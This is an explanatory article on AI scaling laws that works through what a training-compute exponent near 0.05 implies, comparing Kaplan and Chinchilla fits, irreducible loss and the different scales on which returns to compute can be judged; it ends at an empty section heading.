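# What a scaling exponent near 0.05 says about the returns to AI training compute

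## What a scaling exponent is, and why 0.05 is read in two ways

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to experiments, that relates an artificial-intelligence model's performance to the resources used to train it. The best-known scaling laws concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The resource that draws most attention is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). In 2020, researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University found that the prediction error of language models falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute removes about 11% of the error. Some people take this as a sign that more compute helps very little. Others look at the same curve and expect each further tenfold increase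 in compute to add about as much new ability as the last.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model goes through a very large body of text and at each point assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next.

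The loss is the score for this exercise. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the recipe: look up the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, take minus the natural logarithm of each, and average the results. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a text reads "The kettle boiled over" and each word is one token. Given "The", a model assigns "kettle" a probability of 0.02. It then assigns "boiled" 0.25 given "The kettle", and "over" 0.40 given "The kettle boiled". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.91, 1.39 and 0.92. Their average is the loss, 2.07 nats. A loss one nat lower means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 2.72 times higher. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 7.9, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among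 eight equally likely tokens each time. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

If a better model doubles the probability of "kettle" to 0.04 and leaves the probabilities of the other two words unchanged, the loss falls by 11%, to 1.84 nats. Under the 2020 law, a tenfold increase in training compute produces about the same reduction. The improvement can be described as 11% less loss or as twice the probability on the hardest word, though the two descriptions sound different.

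The exponent describes only pretraining. Post-training, which follows it, is now mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. In *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that no public scaling law covers post-training. Amodei replied that his company sees the same pattern there, with scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training.

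### The 2020 experiment

The figure of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, on 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that turn tokens into numbers. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each. They then measured the loss on 660 million tokens kept out of training.

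They varied one resource at a time and made sure that nothing else was the bottleneck. In each case the loss followed a power law, meaning that it was proportional to the resource raised to a fixed power:

L = (k / X)^α

Here X is the resource, k is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent. X is raised to the power −α, but people usually quote the exponent without the minus sign. The percentages and multiples below are calculated from the exponents.

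| Resource | Exponent | Span of the fit | Loss removed by doubling it | Loss removed by ten times as much | Growth that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, well divided | 0.050 | eight tenfolds | 3.4% | 11% | 1,000,000 times |
| Parameters | 0.076 | six tenfolds | 5.1% | 16% | 9,100 times |
| Training data | 0.095 | over two tenfolds | 6.4% | 20% | 1,500 times |

Compute has the smallest exponent because added compute is divided between model size and training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so more compute allows a bigger model, more text, or both. In these fits, the best use of ten times more compute was to train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text, a split that DeepMind's Chinchilla study revised in 2022. When Kaplan and colleagues held the number of tokens per step fixed, which wasted some compute,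 they got an exponent of 0.057. A derivation from their other fits gave 0.054, and "about 0.05" covers all of these values.

The result was robust in some respects. Changing a network's proportions by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss if its size stayed the same. The loss on books, Wikipedia and other text from outside the training set improved in step with the main measure, staying higher by a roughly constant amount.

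"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledges several limits to its results. It offers no theory of why the laws hold. The constant k depends on how text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. A pure power law falls towards zero, but text is partly unpredictable, so no model can remove all of the loss. The paper's compute law and data law also contradict each other when extended far enough. The paper estimates that this happens at about 10,000 petaflop-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, though it says the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It concludes that the laws must break down at or before that point.

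### Why the line looks steep

The charts in the 2020 paper show straight lines running from the top left corner to the bottom right, and they look like rapid progress. The straightness is a real finding. Taking logarithms of both sides of the power law gives

log L = α log k − α log X

so a plot of log L against log X is a straight line that drops by α for each unit across. On doubly logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, every power law is straight, whatever its exponent.

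The steepness of the line, however, depends on how the axes are scaled. Suppose a chart is 16 centimetres wide and covers eight tenfold increases in compute, with two centimetres for each. If the vertical axis also gave two centimetres to every factor of ten, a law with exponent 0.05 would fall by eight millimetres across the chart and look almost flat. If the vertical axis instead covered only the range of the data, stretched to 16 centimetres, the same line would fall at 45 degrees, and so would the line for a law with exponent 0.5. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the research group Forethought in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), made this complaint about the 2020 charts, whose horizontal axes cover many orders of magnitude while the vertical ones cover about half of one. He argued that their slope shows only that some power law holds.

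With the published constant, the compute law gives a loss of 2.66 nats at one petaflop-day (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), 2.37 at ten and 2.11 at a hundred. Each tenfold increase in compute leaves 89% of the previous loss. The improvement shrinks slowly, from 0.29 nats to 0.26, because a power law with so small an exponent is hard to distinguish from a logarithm over a few such increases. Chang's lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describe the 2020 curves as linear-log, meaning that the loss falls by equal steps as the model grows by equal factors. The more hopeful of the two readings relies on these steps being nearly equal.

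### The poor-returns reading and the steady-returns reading

On the poor-returns reading, an exponent of 0.05 means that more compute yields very little improvement. Ord is the main proponent of this reading. He takes the reciprocal of the loss as a measure of accuracy and finds that the compute required grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy wanted, so that reducing the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. He is not much impressed by how smooth the trend is, and calls it proof of "poor but predictable scaling". He accepts that the models improved a great deal from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but objects that each of those generations used about 70 times the compute of the one before, and that in any other field people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. He also allows that real-world effects may scale much better than the loss.

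On the steady-returns reading, each tenfold increase in compute still brings a comparable step in capability, however small the exponent. The best-known version of this view is in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He counts orders of magnitude ("OOMs") of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, and holds that with each one "models predictably, reliably get better". He compares GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-school student's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Amodei suggested in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that a model that costs $1 million to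 train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40%, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60%. He added that another factor of ten may be the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD.

Both camps accept the curve and much of each other's arithmetic. Altman says intelligence grows as the logarithm of resources, so each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources, which is what Ord objects to. In Amodei's illustration, the second 20 points cost an extra $9 million and the third an extra $90 million. The camps disagree about how much each gain is worth. Altman holds that the value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", so the gains justify their cost. Ord thinks this is possible but leaves the question open. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, takes a position between them,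 arguing that progress has remained economically meaningful despite diminishing returns.

None of the three statements of the steady-returns reading is a measurement. Aschenbrenner calls the comparison with schoolchildren flawed, and Amodei's percentages are made up to show a pattern. Altman and Amodei also lead companies whose spending plans depend on the reading being right, though Amodei co-authored the 2020 paper and knows the curves first-hand. Kaplan and colleagues allowed for either view. They wrote that power laws mean diminishing returns, but they also warned that smooth improvement in the loss may hide changes in capability that look qualitative. They thought that whether a lower loss would translate into better performance on useful tasks still needed to be investigated.

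### What depends on the answer

Forecasts of transformative AI within a few years often assume that further tenfold increases in compute will keep bringing useful gains. Aschenbrenner projected that effective compute would grow another 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. He expected this to produce a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, perhaps enough to reach artificial general intelligence, which he describes as models as smart as PhDs or experts that can work beside people as colleagues. Under the 2020 law, the same 100,000-fold increase would reduce the loss by 44%, less than half. This calculation is rough at best, because GPT-4 was already beyond the range where the law was expected to hold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly ten to fifty times the point at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their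 laws to fail.

More recent forecasts have the same structure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that if the scaling laws continue for only another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning machines with the ability of Nobel Prize winners across many fields. In an earlier essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he acknowledged that the continuation "is not certain". These forecasts leave governments very little time to prepare. But if each tenfold increase in training compute brings gains as small as the exponent makes them look, developers could run short of money, electricity or training data before they build such machines.

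An argument from the exponent to either conclusion passes through several steps, and it can go wrong at each. Someone judging it has to ask:

1. Which loss does the exponent describe? The total includes the irreducible part, and a tenfold removes a larger share of the rest.
2. On what scale should one judge returns? Loss, its reciprocal and perplexity can each make the same curve look different.
3. How many skills can a small drop in loss hold, when the loss is an average over all tokens and a new skill may affect only a few of them?
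4. Do small gains in accuracy compound over long tasks, where a single mistake can spoil the whole?
5. Does measured performance on tasks rise by similar steps for each tenfold?
6. Does the loss of the newest and largest models still fall in the way the early, much smaller experiments would lead one to expect?
7. What does a gain per tenfold come to per year, given how fast compute and algorithms are improving, and what does it come to per dollar?

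## Finding which loss the exponent describes and what each tenfold removes

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their exponent of 0.05 to the total loss, the average computed in the kettle example, without subtracting anything. The 11% that a tenfold increase in compute removes is therefore 11% of the total, which includes whatever part of the loss no model could remove. Many later studies subtract an estimate of that part before fitting a law, and their exponents are often two or three times as large, so exponents of 0.05 and 0.15 can describe much the same models.

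### Total, irreducible and reducible loss

Suppose a story reads "She tossed the coin and it came up heads". A perfect model would split its probability evenly between "heads" and "tails", so its loss on that token would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however much compute was used to train it. Most text is less random than a coin toss, but names, dates and the choice between synonyms all leave some uncertainty. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the example of the first token of a sequence, which a model can predict only from the overall frequencies of tokens. The average of these unavoidable losses is the irreducible loss, or floor, usually written as E. The rest of the total loss L is the reducible loss, L − E.

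Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling-off in their data and left the floor out of their equation, but they guessed that it might lie near 1.7 nats per token, based on where their compute law and data law intersect. They also gave a reason to care about the distance from the floor. Adding a string of random tokens to every text would raise every model's loss by the same constant without making any model worse. They wrote that the loss above this noise would be "a more meaningful performance metric", and that even a small decrease in it might mean a large gain in quality.

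Anyone can measure the total loss, but a figure for the reducible loss is only as good as the estimate of E used to calculate it. For two models tested on the same text, the gap in nats is the same with either loss because E cancels. The percentage gap depends on which loss is used, and this matters for the exponent because it describes percentage changes in loss.

### The Chinchilla fit and its refit

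The standard equation with a floor comes from the Chinchilla study. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E stands for the loss of an ideal predictor. The term A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

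The equation has no compute in it, but an exponent for compute follows in a few lines. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with compute fixed, 1% more parameters means 1% less text. That trade lowers the parameter term by a% of its size and raises the data term by b% of its size. At the best split the two changes cancel:

a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

The two terms therefore keep a fixed ratio as compute grows, which means that they shrink at the same rate. If N grows as C^p, then D grows as C^(1−p), and equal rates require a·p = b·(1−p), so p = b/(a + b). Each term then falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)), and so does their sum:

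L − E = K / C^(ab/(a+b))

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28 the exponent is 0.0952 / 0.62, or about 0.154. It applies to the reducible loss alone.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked this fit for Epoch AI in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They read the losses off a published chart, using each point's position and colour, and refitted the equation to 240 runs. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which makes the compute exponent about 0.178. A lead Chinchilla author later confirmed one cause of the difference. DeepMind's software had averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the search for the best constants stop too early. The published text also rounds b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for 100 billion training tokens.

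The refit deserves more trust. It implies that the best use of compute is about 20 training tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods and with the Chinchilla model itself. Their original equation implies about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues also estimate that the original confidence interval for the split was so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

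The correction reduces Chinchilla's estimated room for improvement by nearly a third. The model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the original constants, unrounded, its loss is 0.23 nats above a floor of 1.69. With the refit, it is 0.16 nats above a floor of 1.82.

### Why the 2020 exponent is so much smaller

Part of the gap between 0.05 and 0.15 comes from the floor, the constant part of the loss. Because the floor never shrinks, the total loss falls by a smaller percentage than the reducible part, so a power law fitted to the total is shallower. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports exponents of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one for the same training runs. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the losses of six Pythia models, a public family of different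 sizes trained on the same text. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent for parameters and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times as large. They warn that the omission can easily shrink an exponent by more than a factor of two.

How the 2020 study counted compute accounts for more of the gap. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, from both their parameter and compute counts. This hardly matters in a large model, but in one with about ten million other parameters, embeddings make up half the total. Excluding them therefore understates compute most for the smallest runs, which stretches the left end of the horizontal axis and flattens the curve.

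Pearce and Song ran a simulation to test whether these choices could explain the discrepancy. They assumed the Chinchilla equation was correct and used it to generate training curves for 20 imaginary models with between 790 and 1.58 billion parameters, roughly the 2020 range. Then they left embeddings out of the count and fitted a power law with no floor. The exponent was 0.066 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.069 with the refit, close to the 2020 study's unadjusted 0.057. So if the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.15 to 0.18, the 2020 researchers should have seen about 0.07. Pearce and Song attributed the remaining difference to smaller causes, such as the two studies' different texts and tokenizers.

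*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) used over 900 new training runs, on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, to find out why the two studies gave conflicting advice on model size. It found three causes: the compute used by a model's last layer was not counted, the warm-up period was too long for small models, and the optimizer settings did not suit every size. These errors nearly cancelled in the curve of loss against compute. The warm-up and optimizer settings made the loss of small runs higher than it should have been, while omitting the last layer understated their compute, so the curve with all the original choices almost coincides with the fully corrected one.

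Porian and colleagues then fitted a power law with a floor to the corrected runs and got an exponent of about 0.1, twice the 2020 figure. A larger run of 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP fell on the trend the fit predicted. The corrections barely moved the curve, so the doubling seems to come more from including the floor than from the corrections.

The two laws predict similar losses over a wide range of compute. The forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* writes both as functions of compute alone. At 10²⁰ FLOP, its formulas give 2.64 nats for the 2020 law and 2.61 for the Chinchilla law. At 10²², they give 2.10 and 2.14. At 10²⁴, they give 1.66 and 1.91, and the 2020 law's prediction is by then below the minimum loss that the Chinchilla law approaches as compute grows.

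### How well anyone knows the floor

Researchers cannot observe E, so they estimate it by extending a curve past the best model in the sample. The estimate and the exponent are linked. A lower E counts more of the loss as reducible, so the same drop in nats is a smaller share of the reducible loss, and the exponent is smaller. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models trained on text and images, found that lowering E reduced every exponent it fitted. Setting E to zero, its lowest possible value, gives the 2020 form of the law.

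Small experiments provide little information about where the floor lies. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares several independent fits, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fits agree well near the data, but their estimates of the floor vary "wildly". The paper concludes that no such estimate is reliable until the curve has visibly begun to level off.

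Larger datasets do not remove the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla equation in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good fits by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of this spread arose because the usual method missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of 75.

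The irreducible loss E depends on the kind of model and the text, so a value from one study can't be used in another as a constant of the language. Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks with only two layers and a 100-token context, and their Chinchilla-style fit gave E = 2.80, a whole nat above the figure from the refit. A shallow model with a short context, trained on different text with a different tokenizer, levels off at a different loss.

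It makes sense to give a range for the floor. Any loss that a real model has reached on a text is an upper limit on the floor for that text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives a range in bits per byte, a version of the loss that does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Its working floor is 0.593, which comes from an extrapolation. The upper end is 0.638, the lowest loss in its comparison, which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi-K2-Base achieved. On those figures, between 0% and 7% of Kimi's loss is reducible.

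An exponent for the reducible loss is therefore less certain than three decimal places imply. On the same Chinchilla data, Barkeshli and colleagues got 0.178 with the equation and 0.16 with a neural-network fit. In the studies here that report both a floor and a compute exponent, the exponent ranges from 0.065 to a little over 0.2, so all of them correct the 0.05 figure upwards.

### What each tenfold removes

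Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the relevant loss by 10^(−exponent), and halving that loss takes 2^(1/exponent) times the compute. The table applies these two formulas, and its last column compares the drop in nats from the fifth tenfold increase with the drop from the first.

| Exponent | Loss it applies to | Where it comes from | Share removed by a tenfold | Compute needed to halve that loss | Fifth drop as a share of the first |
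|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | total | Kaplan and colleagues | 10.9% | about 1,000,000 times | 63% |
| 0.1 | reducible | Porian and colleagues | 20.6% | about 1,000 times | 40% |
| 0.154 | reducible | Hoffmann and colleagues | 29.9% | about 90 times | 24% |
| 0.178 | reducible | Besiroglu and colleagues | 33.6% | about 50 times | 19% |
| 0.5 | either | for comparison only | 68.4% | 4 times | 1% |

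The factor of a million is for halving the total loss, and the factor of 90 is for halving only the reducible loss, so the smaller number does not show an improvement in the returns to compute. A model at 2.0 nats with a floor of 1.69 halves its reducible loss when it reaches 1.845, which lowers its total loss by less than 8%.

Aschenbrenner projected 100,000-fold growth in effective compute after GPT-4. Under the 2020 law, that growth removes 44% of the total loss. Under the Chinchilla law, it lowers the loss of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is inside Epoch AI's range for GPT-4, from about 1.82 nats to about 1.72. This fall removes 83% of the reducible loss but only 6% of the total. A 44% fall from the same starting point would take the loss to about 1.0 nats, well below any published estimate of the floor for similar text and tokens. These figures are rough, but they show that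 someone who relies on 0.05 to argue for poor returns is using the law that predicts the larger fall in total loss at this scale.

### How fast the gains fade

Write r for 10^(−exponent), the share of the loss that a tenfold leaves behind, and R for the loss at the start. After n tenfolds the loss is R·rⁿ, so the drop from the nth tenfold is

R·rⁿ⁻¹ − R·rⁿ = R·rⁿ⁻¹·(1 − r)

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by r times as much as the one before, so the fifth reduction is r⁴ times the first. With an exponent of 0.05, r is 0.891 and the fifth reduction is 63% as large as the first. The fifth is 24% as large with an exponent of 0.154 (r = 0.701) and 1% as large with an exponent of 0.5 (r = 0.316).

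The exponent therefore determines both how large the gains are and how long they last. Each tenfold increase in compute removes a share 1 − r of the loss and leaves r. When the exponent is small, r is close to one, so each gain is small and the next is nearly as large. With a large exponent, such as 0.5, the first tenfold would remove most of the loss, and later gains would soon shrink to almost nothing.

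This is also why the 2020 curve looks almost straight when only the compute axis is logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss in proportion to its current value, so the gains halve only when the loss halves. At an exponent of 0.05, that takes a million times the compute, a wider range than most charts cover. A straight line drawn from the 2020 law's value at one petaflop-day to its value at a thousand stays within 0.04 nats of the curve.

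With the Chinchilla exponent, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute halves after compute has grown only 90 times. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.69 nats, one nat above the Chinchilla floor. The next five tenfold increases in compute would lower its loss as follows.

| Tenfold | Drop with 0.05 on total loss | Loss afterwards | Drop with 0.154 on reducible loss | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
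| First | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.30 | 2.39 |
| Second | 0.26 | 2.14 | 0.21 | 2.18 |
| Third | 0.23 | 1.90 | 0.15 | 2.04 |
| Fourth | 0.21 | 1.70 | 0.10 | 1.93 |
| Fifth | 0.18 | 1.51 | 0.07 | 1.86 |

The two laws predict almost the same drop in loss for the first tenfold increase in compute. For the fifth, the Chinchilla fit predicts well under half the drop that the 2020 law does, even though its exponent is larger. By then, the 2020 law predicts a loss below the minimum that the Chinchilla fit allows.

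Replacing 0.05 with 0.154 weakens the steady-returns reading it is meant to defend. The new exponent makes a tenfold increase in compute sound nearly three times as effective, since it removes 30% of the loss it describes, compared with 11% for the old one. But each step in nats is then 30% smaller than the last, and the reading was attractive because the steps were nearly equal. The final tenths of a nat may hold the most valuable abilities, as Kaplan and colleagues allowed, but neither exponent is evidence of what a nat is worth.

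### The slope at a single point

People often estimate an exponent from two or three recent models, by plotting total loss on doubly logarithmic axes and measuring the slope. If the loss has a floor, that slope is not a constant. Write g for the exponent on the reducible loss. A 1% increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by g% of itself, which is g × (L − E) / 100 nats. Dividing by L turns this into a share of the total, and the local slope is

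g × (L − E) / L

At a loss of 2.0 with a floor of 1.69, the reducible part is 0.31 nats, or 15.5% of the total. An exponent of 0.154 on the reducible loss therefore corresponds to an exponent of about 0.024 on the total loss (0.154 × 0.155). The next tenfold increase in compute removes 0.093 nats, which is 30% of the reducible loss and 4.6% of the total. With the refit's constants, the exponent on the total loss is lower at the same loss, about 0.016.

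The same formula gives a slope of 0.067 at a loss of 3.0 and 0.05 at a loss of 2.5. With its original constants, the Chinchilla law reaches a loss of 2.5 nats at about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, near the upper end of the compute range in the 2020 experiments. On this view, 0.05 was a fair estimate of the slope for models of that time, and the slope has been falling since, though the underlying law hasn't changed.

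Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that total loss should curve on log-log axes. Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature along their frontier but left it for later work. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* reports an effective exponent of about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale, and suggests that published figures near 0.05 may average over two phases. A single law with a floor would produce a similar pattern, and a few training runs can rarely distinguish the two explanations.

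### Signs that an argument has mixed the two losses

Most of the mistakes come from combining an exponent from one kind of fit with a loss from the other, and they are easy to spot if you know the numbers.

- The argument applies 0.05 to the loss above a floor. At 2.0 nats with a floor of 1.69, this predicts a drop of 0.034 nats from the next tenfold, about a third of what the Chinchilla fit gives.
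- It takes 30% off the total loss. From 2.0 nats that leaves 1.4, below the floor in both versions of the Chinchilla fit.
- It keeps halving the total loss. Ord's example of going from 6 to 3 stays above the floor. Another halving, to 1.5, would be out of reach at any price if the Chinchilla floor is even roughly right.
- It treats a falling slope as evidence that scaling has stopped working. A drop from 0.05 to 0.024 is what the Chinchilla law predicts between 2.5 and 2.0 nats. To show a real slowdown, someone would have to show that the reducible loss is falling more slowly than before, and that the result survives a reasonable range of floors.
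- It subtracts one study's floor from another study's loss, although the text, the tokens and the length of context all move the floor.
- It ranks exponents from different papers without asking how the researchers fitted them. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed the field and found that the choice of equation, training set-up and optimization method can each change the fitted law and with it a study's conclusions. An exponent quoted without its floor, or without a statement that there was none, is not yet usable in an argument about returns.

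## Choosing the scale on which returns are judged

The loss, the reciprocal of the loss, the perplexity and the probability a model assigns to a whole page all measure how well the model predicts text. Each can be calculated from any of the others, but they give very different impressions of what ten times the compute achieves. Ord's case for poor returns uses the reciprocal of the loss.

### Ord's argument, step by step

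Ord's Forethought essay begins with a chart that OpenAI published in 2024 for o1, a reasoning model. The chart shows the model's score on a hard mathematics contest for high-school students rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis. Ord points out that equal gains in the score therefore took exponentially more compute. Computer scientists usually call a problem intractable, at least for the method in use, when the compute it needs grows exponentially, because compute often grows this way when a program tries every possible answer.

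He then turns to the 2020 law. With a for his measure of accuracy, 1/L, and C for training compute, the law L = (k/C)^0.05 becomes

a = (C/k)^0.05, and so C = k · a²⁰

Doubling this accuracy therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute, as in his example of a loss falling from 6 to 3. By the same steps, the training data required grows as roughly the 11th power of this accuracy, and the number of parameters as roughly the 13th.

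Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the computation it requires grows polynomially and intractable if it grows exponentially, and a 20th power is still a polynomial. Ord thinks this standard makes the scaling laws look better than they are, because the powers that come up in computer science are rarely above three. He also doesn't think better algorithms help much. On the estimates he cites, they cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, which lowers k but leaves the exponent at 20. He finds the Chinchilla study even more discouraging, because its curve of loss against compute bends on log-log axes. He takes this to mean that the compute required grows faster than a polynomial.

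Ord made the same case without algebra in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He said that people who had not yet seen the scaling laws would have hoped to halve the error with less than a million times the compute.

### What halving the loss means

Calling the loss "error" can mislead. In the interview, both Ord and his host, Rob Wiblin, slip into talking about an error rate, and halving an error rate means making half as many mistakes. The loss is already a logarithm, so halving it takes the square root of the probability the model gives the actual next token. At a loss of 6 nats, that probability is about 0.25% (as a geometric mean). At 3 nats it is 5%, which is 20 times as high, and perplexity falls from about 403 to 20. This is still a small improvement for a million times the compute, but it is considerably larger than halving the number of mistakes.

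The comparison with intractable problems also depends on the choice of measure. Computer scientists normally relate the resources an algorithm needs to the size of its input, such as the number of cities on a delivery route. Ord relates them to the quality of the result, which has no standard unit. If we measure quality by the mean probability per token instead of by 1/L, a 1% rise in quality lowers the loss by 0.01 nats, which is 1/L per cent of the loss. Under the 2020 law, this takes about 20/L per cent more compute. The power relating compute to quality is then 3.3 at a loss of 6 nats, 6.7 at 3 nats and 10 at 2 nats. If we instead measure quality by the logarithm of Ord's accuracy, the same law becomes exponential.

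So the power of 20 comes from measuring quality as the reciprocal of the loss. Whether the compute required grows polynomially or exponentially with quality also depends on how quality is defined. Ord's pessimism still has some support on the more favorable scale, because the power relating compute to quality rises there as models improve.

### One tenfold on seven scales

The table shows what the 2020 law predicts when compute increases tenfold, from one petaflop-day to ten. It includes the gain over a model that gives every token the same probability. Such a model would have a loss of 10.82 nats, because the vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used has 50,257 tokens.

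| Scale | At one petaflop-day | At ten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nats gained over blind guessing | 8.17 | 8.46 | up 3.5% |
| Loss | 2.66 | 2.37 | down 11% |
| Ord's accuracy (1/loss) | 0.376 | 0.422 | up 12% |
| Perplexity | 14.3 | 10.7 | down 25% |
| Loss above a floor of 1.69 | 0.97 | 0.68 | down 30% |
| Mean probability per token | 7.0% | 9.4% | up 34% |
| Probability of a 1,000-token text | 10⁻¹¹⁵⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰²⁹ | up about 10¹²⁵ times |

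Every row describes the same two models, so a critic of scaling could quote 3.5%, a less favorable figure than any in Ord's essay, and an enthusiast could quote a number with 125 zeros.

A small drop in loss can look enormous when it is expressed as the probability of a whole text. A drop of 0.05 nats per token raises the geometric mean probability per token by about 5%, but it makes a text of 1,000 tokens e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as likely. For a text of 2,000 tokens, the factor is the square of that, so its size depends on the length of text chosen as well as on the drop in loss.

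Perplexity has a milder form of this problem. Taylor and McCoy explain in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that it depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes different models hard to compare. The 2020 dataset has 1.4 tokens per word and 4.3 characters per token. When the loss goes from 6 to 3 nats per token, perplexity per token falls by a factor of 20. Perplexity per word falls by a factor of 67, from about 4,400, and perplexity per character only halves, from 4 to 2. The loss halves in all three cases, because changing the unit multiplies both losses by the same number.

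This is a real advantage of Ord's measure, but the reciprocal depends on where zero is set. If the random tokens that Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding to each text raised every loss by one nat, Ord's fall from 6 to 3 would become a fall from 7 to 4, which is not a halving. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, and the ratio changes if both are converted to Fahrenheit. Comparing one drop in loss with another avoids dependence on either the unit or the zero point. Under the 2020 law, the fifth tenfold increase in compute removes 63% as many nats as the first, whether loss is measured per word or per character, and with or without the added noise. This ratio measures how quickly the gains shrink, but not how much they matter.

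### Choosing a scale for a purpose

A scale deserves special weight only when someone wants what it measures. Someone who uses a language model to compress an archive, for example, cares about the loss because it determines the size of the compressed file. A million tokens take up about 1.08 megabytes at a loss of 6 nats per token and 0.54 megabytes at 3. For this person, the loss is the right scale and Ord's verdict is correct, since a millionfold increase in compute would only halve the storage bill.

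The probability of a whole text would matter to someone trying to get the model to produce one particular page by chance. Even after the tenfold increase in the table, that would take about 10¹⁰²⁹ attempts on average, so the most dramatic number in the table describes a gain with no practical value.

Most people who pay for a language model want correct answers, working code or a usable draft, and no formula converts the loss into any of these. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the AI industry has used "scaling" for many things, including longer reasoning and better data. The essay finds clear laws only for how a model's loss on one kind of text depends on its number of parameters and the amount of text it is trained on from that same source.

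Higher likelihood also doesn't always mean higher quality, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) cites two relevant findings. Theis and colleagues showed in 2015 that generative models can score well on likelihood and still produce poor samples. Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019 that language models write better text when a program samples from their more likely tokens than when it searches for the most probable continuation. The second finding is about generating text from a given model, so it is weak evidence about whether a model with a lower loss is better, but it does show that people don't prefer text simply because it is the most probable.

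### Diminishing returns in loss and in capability

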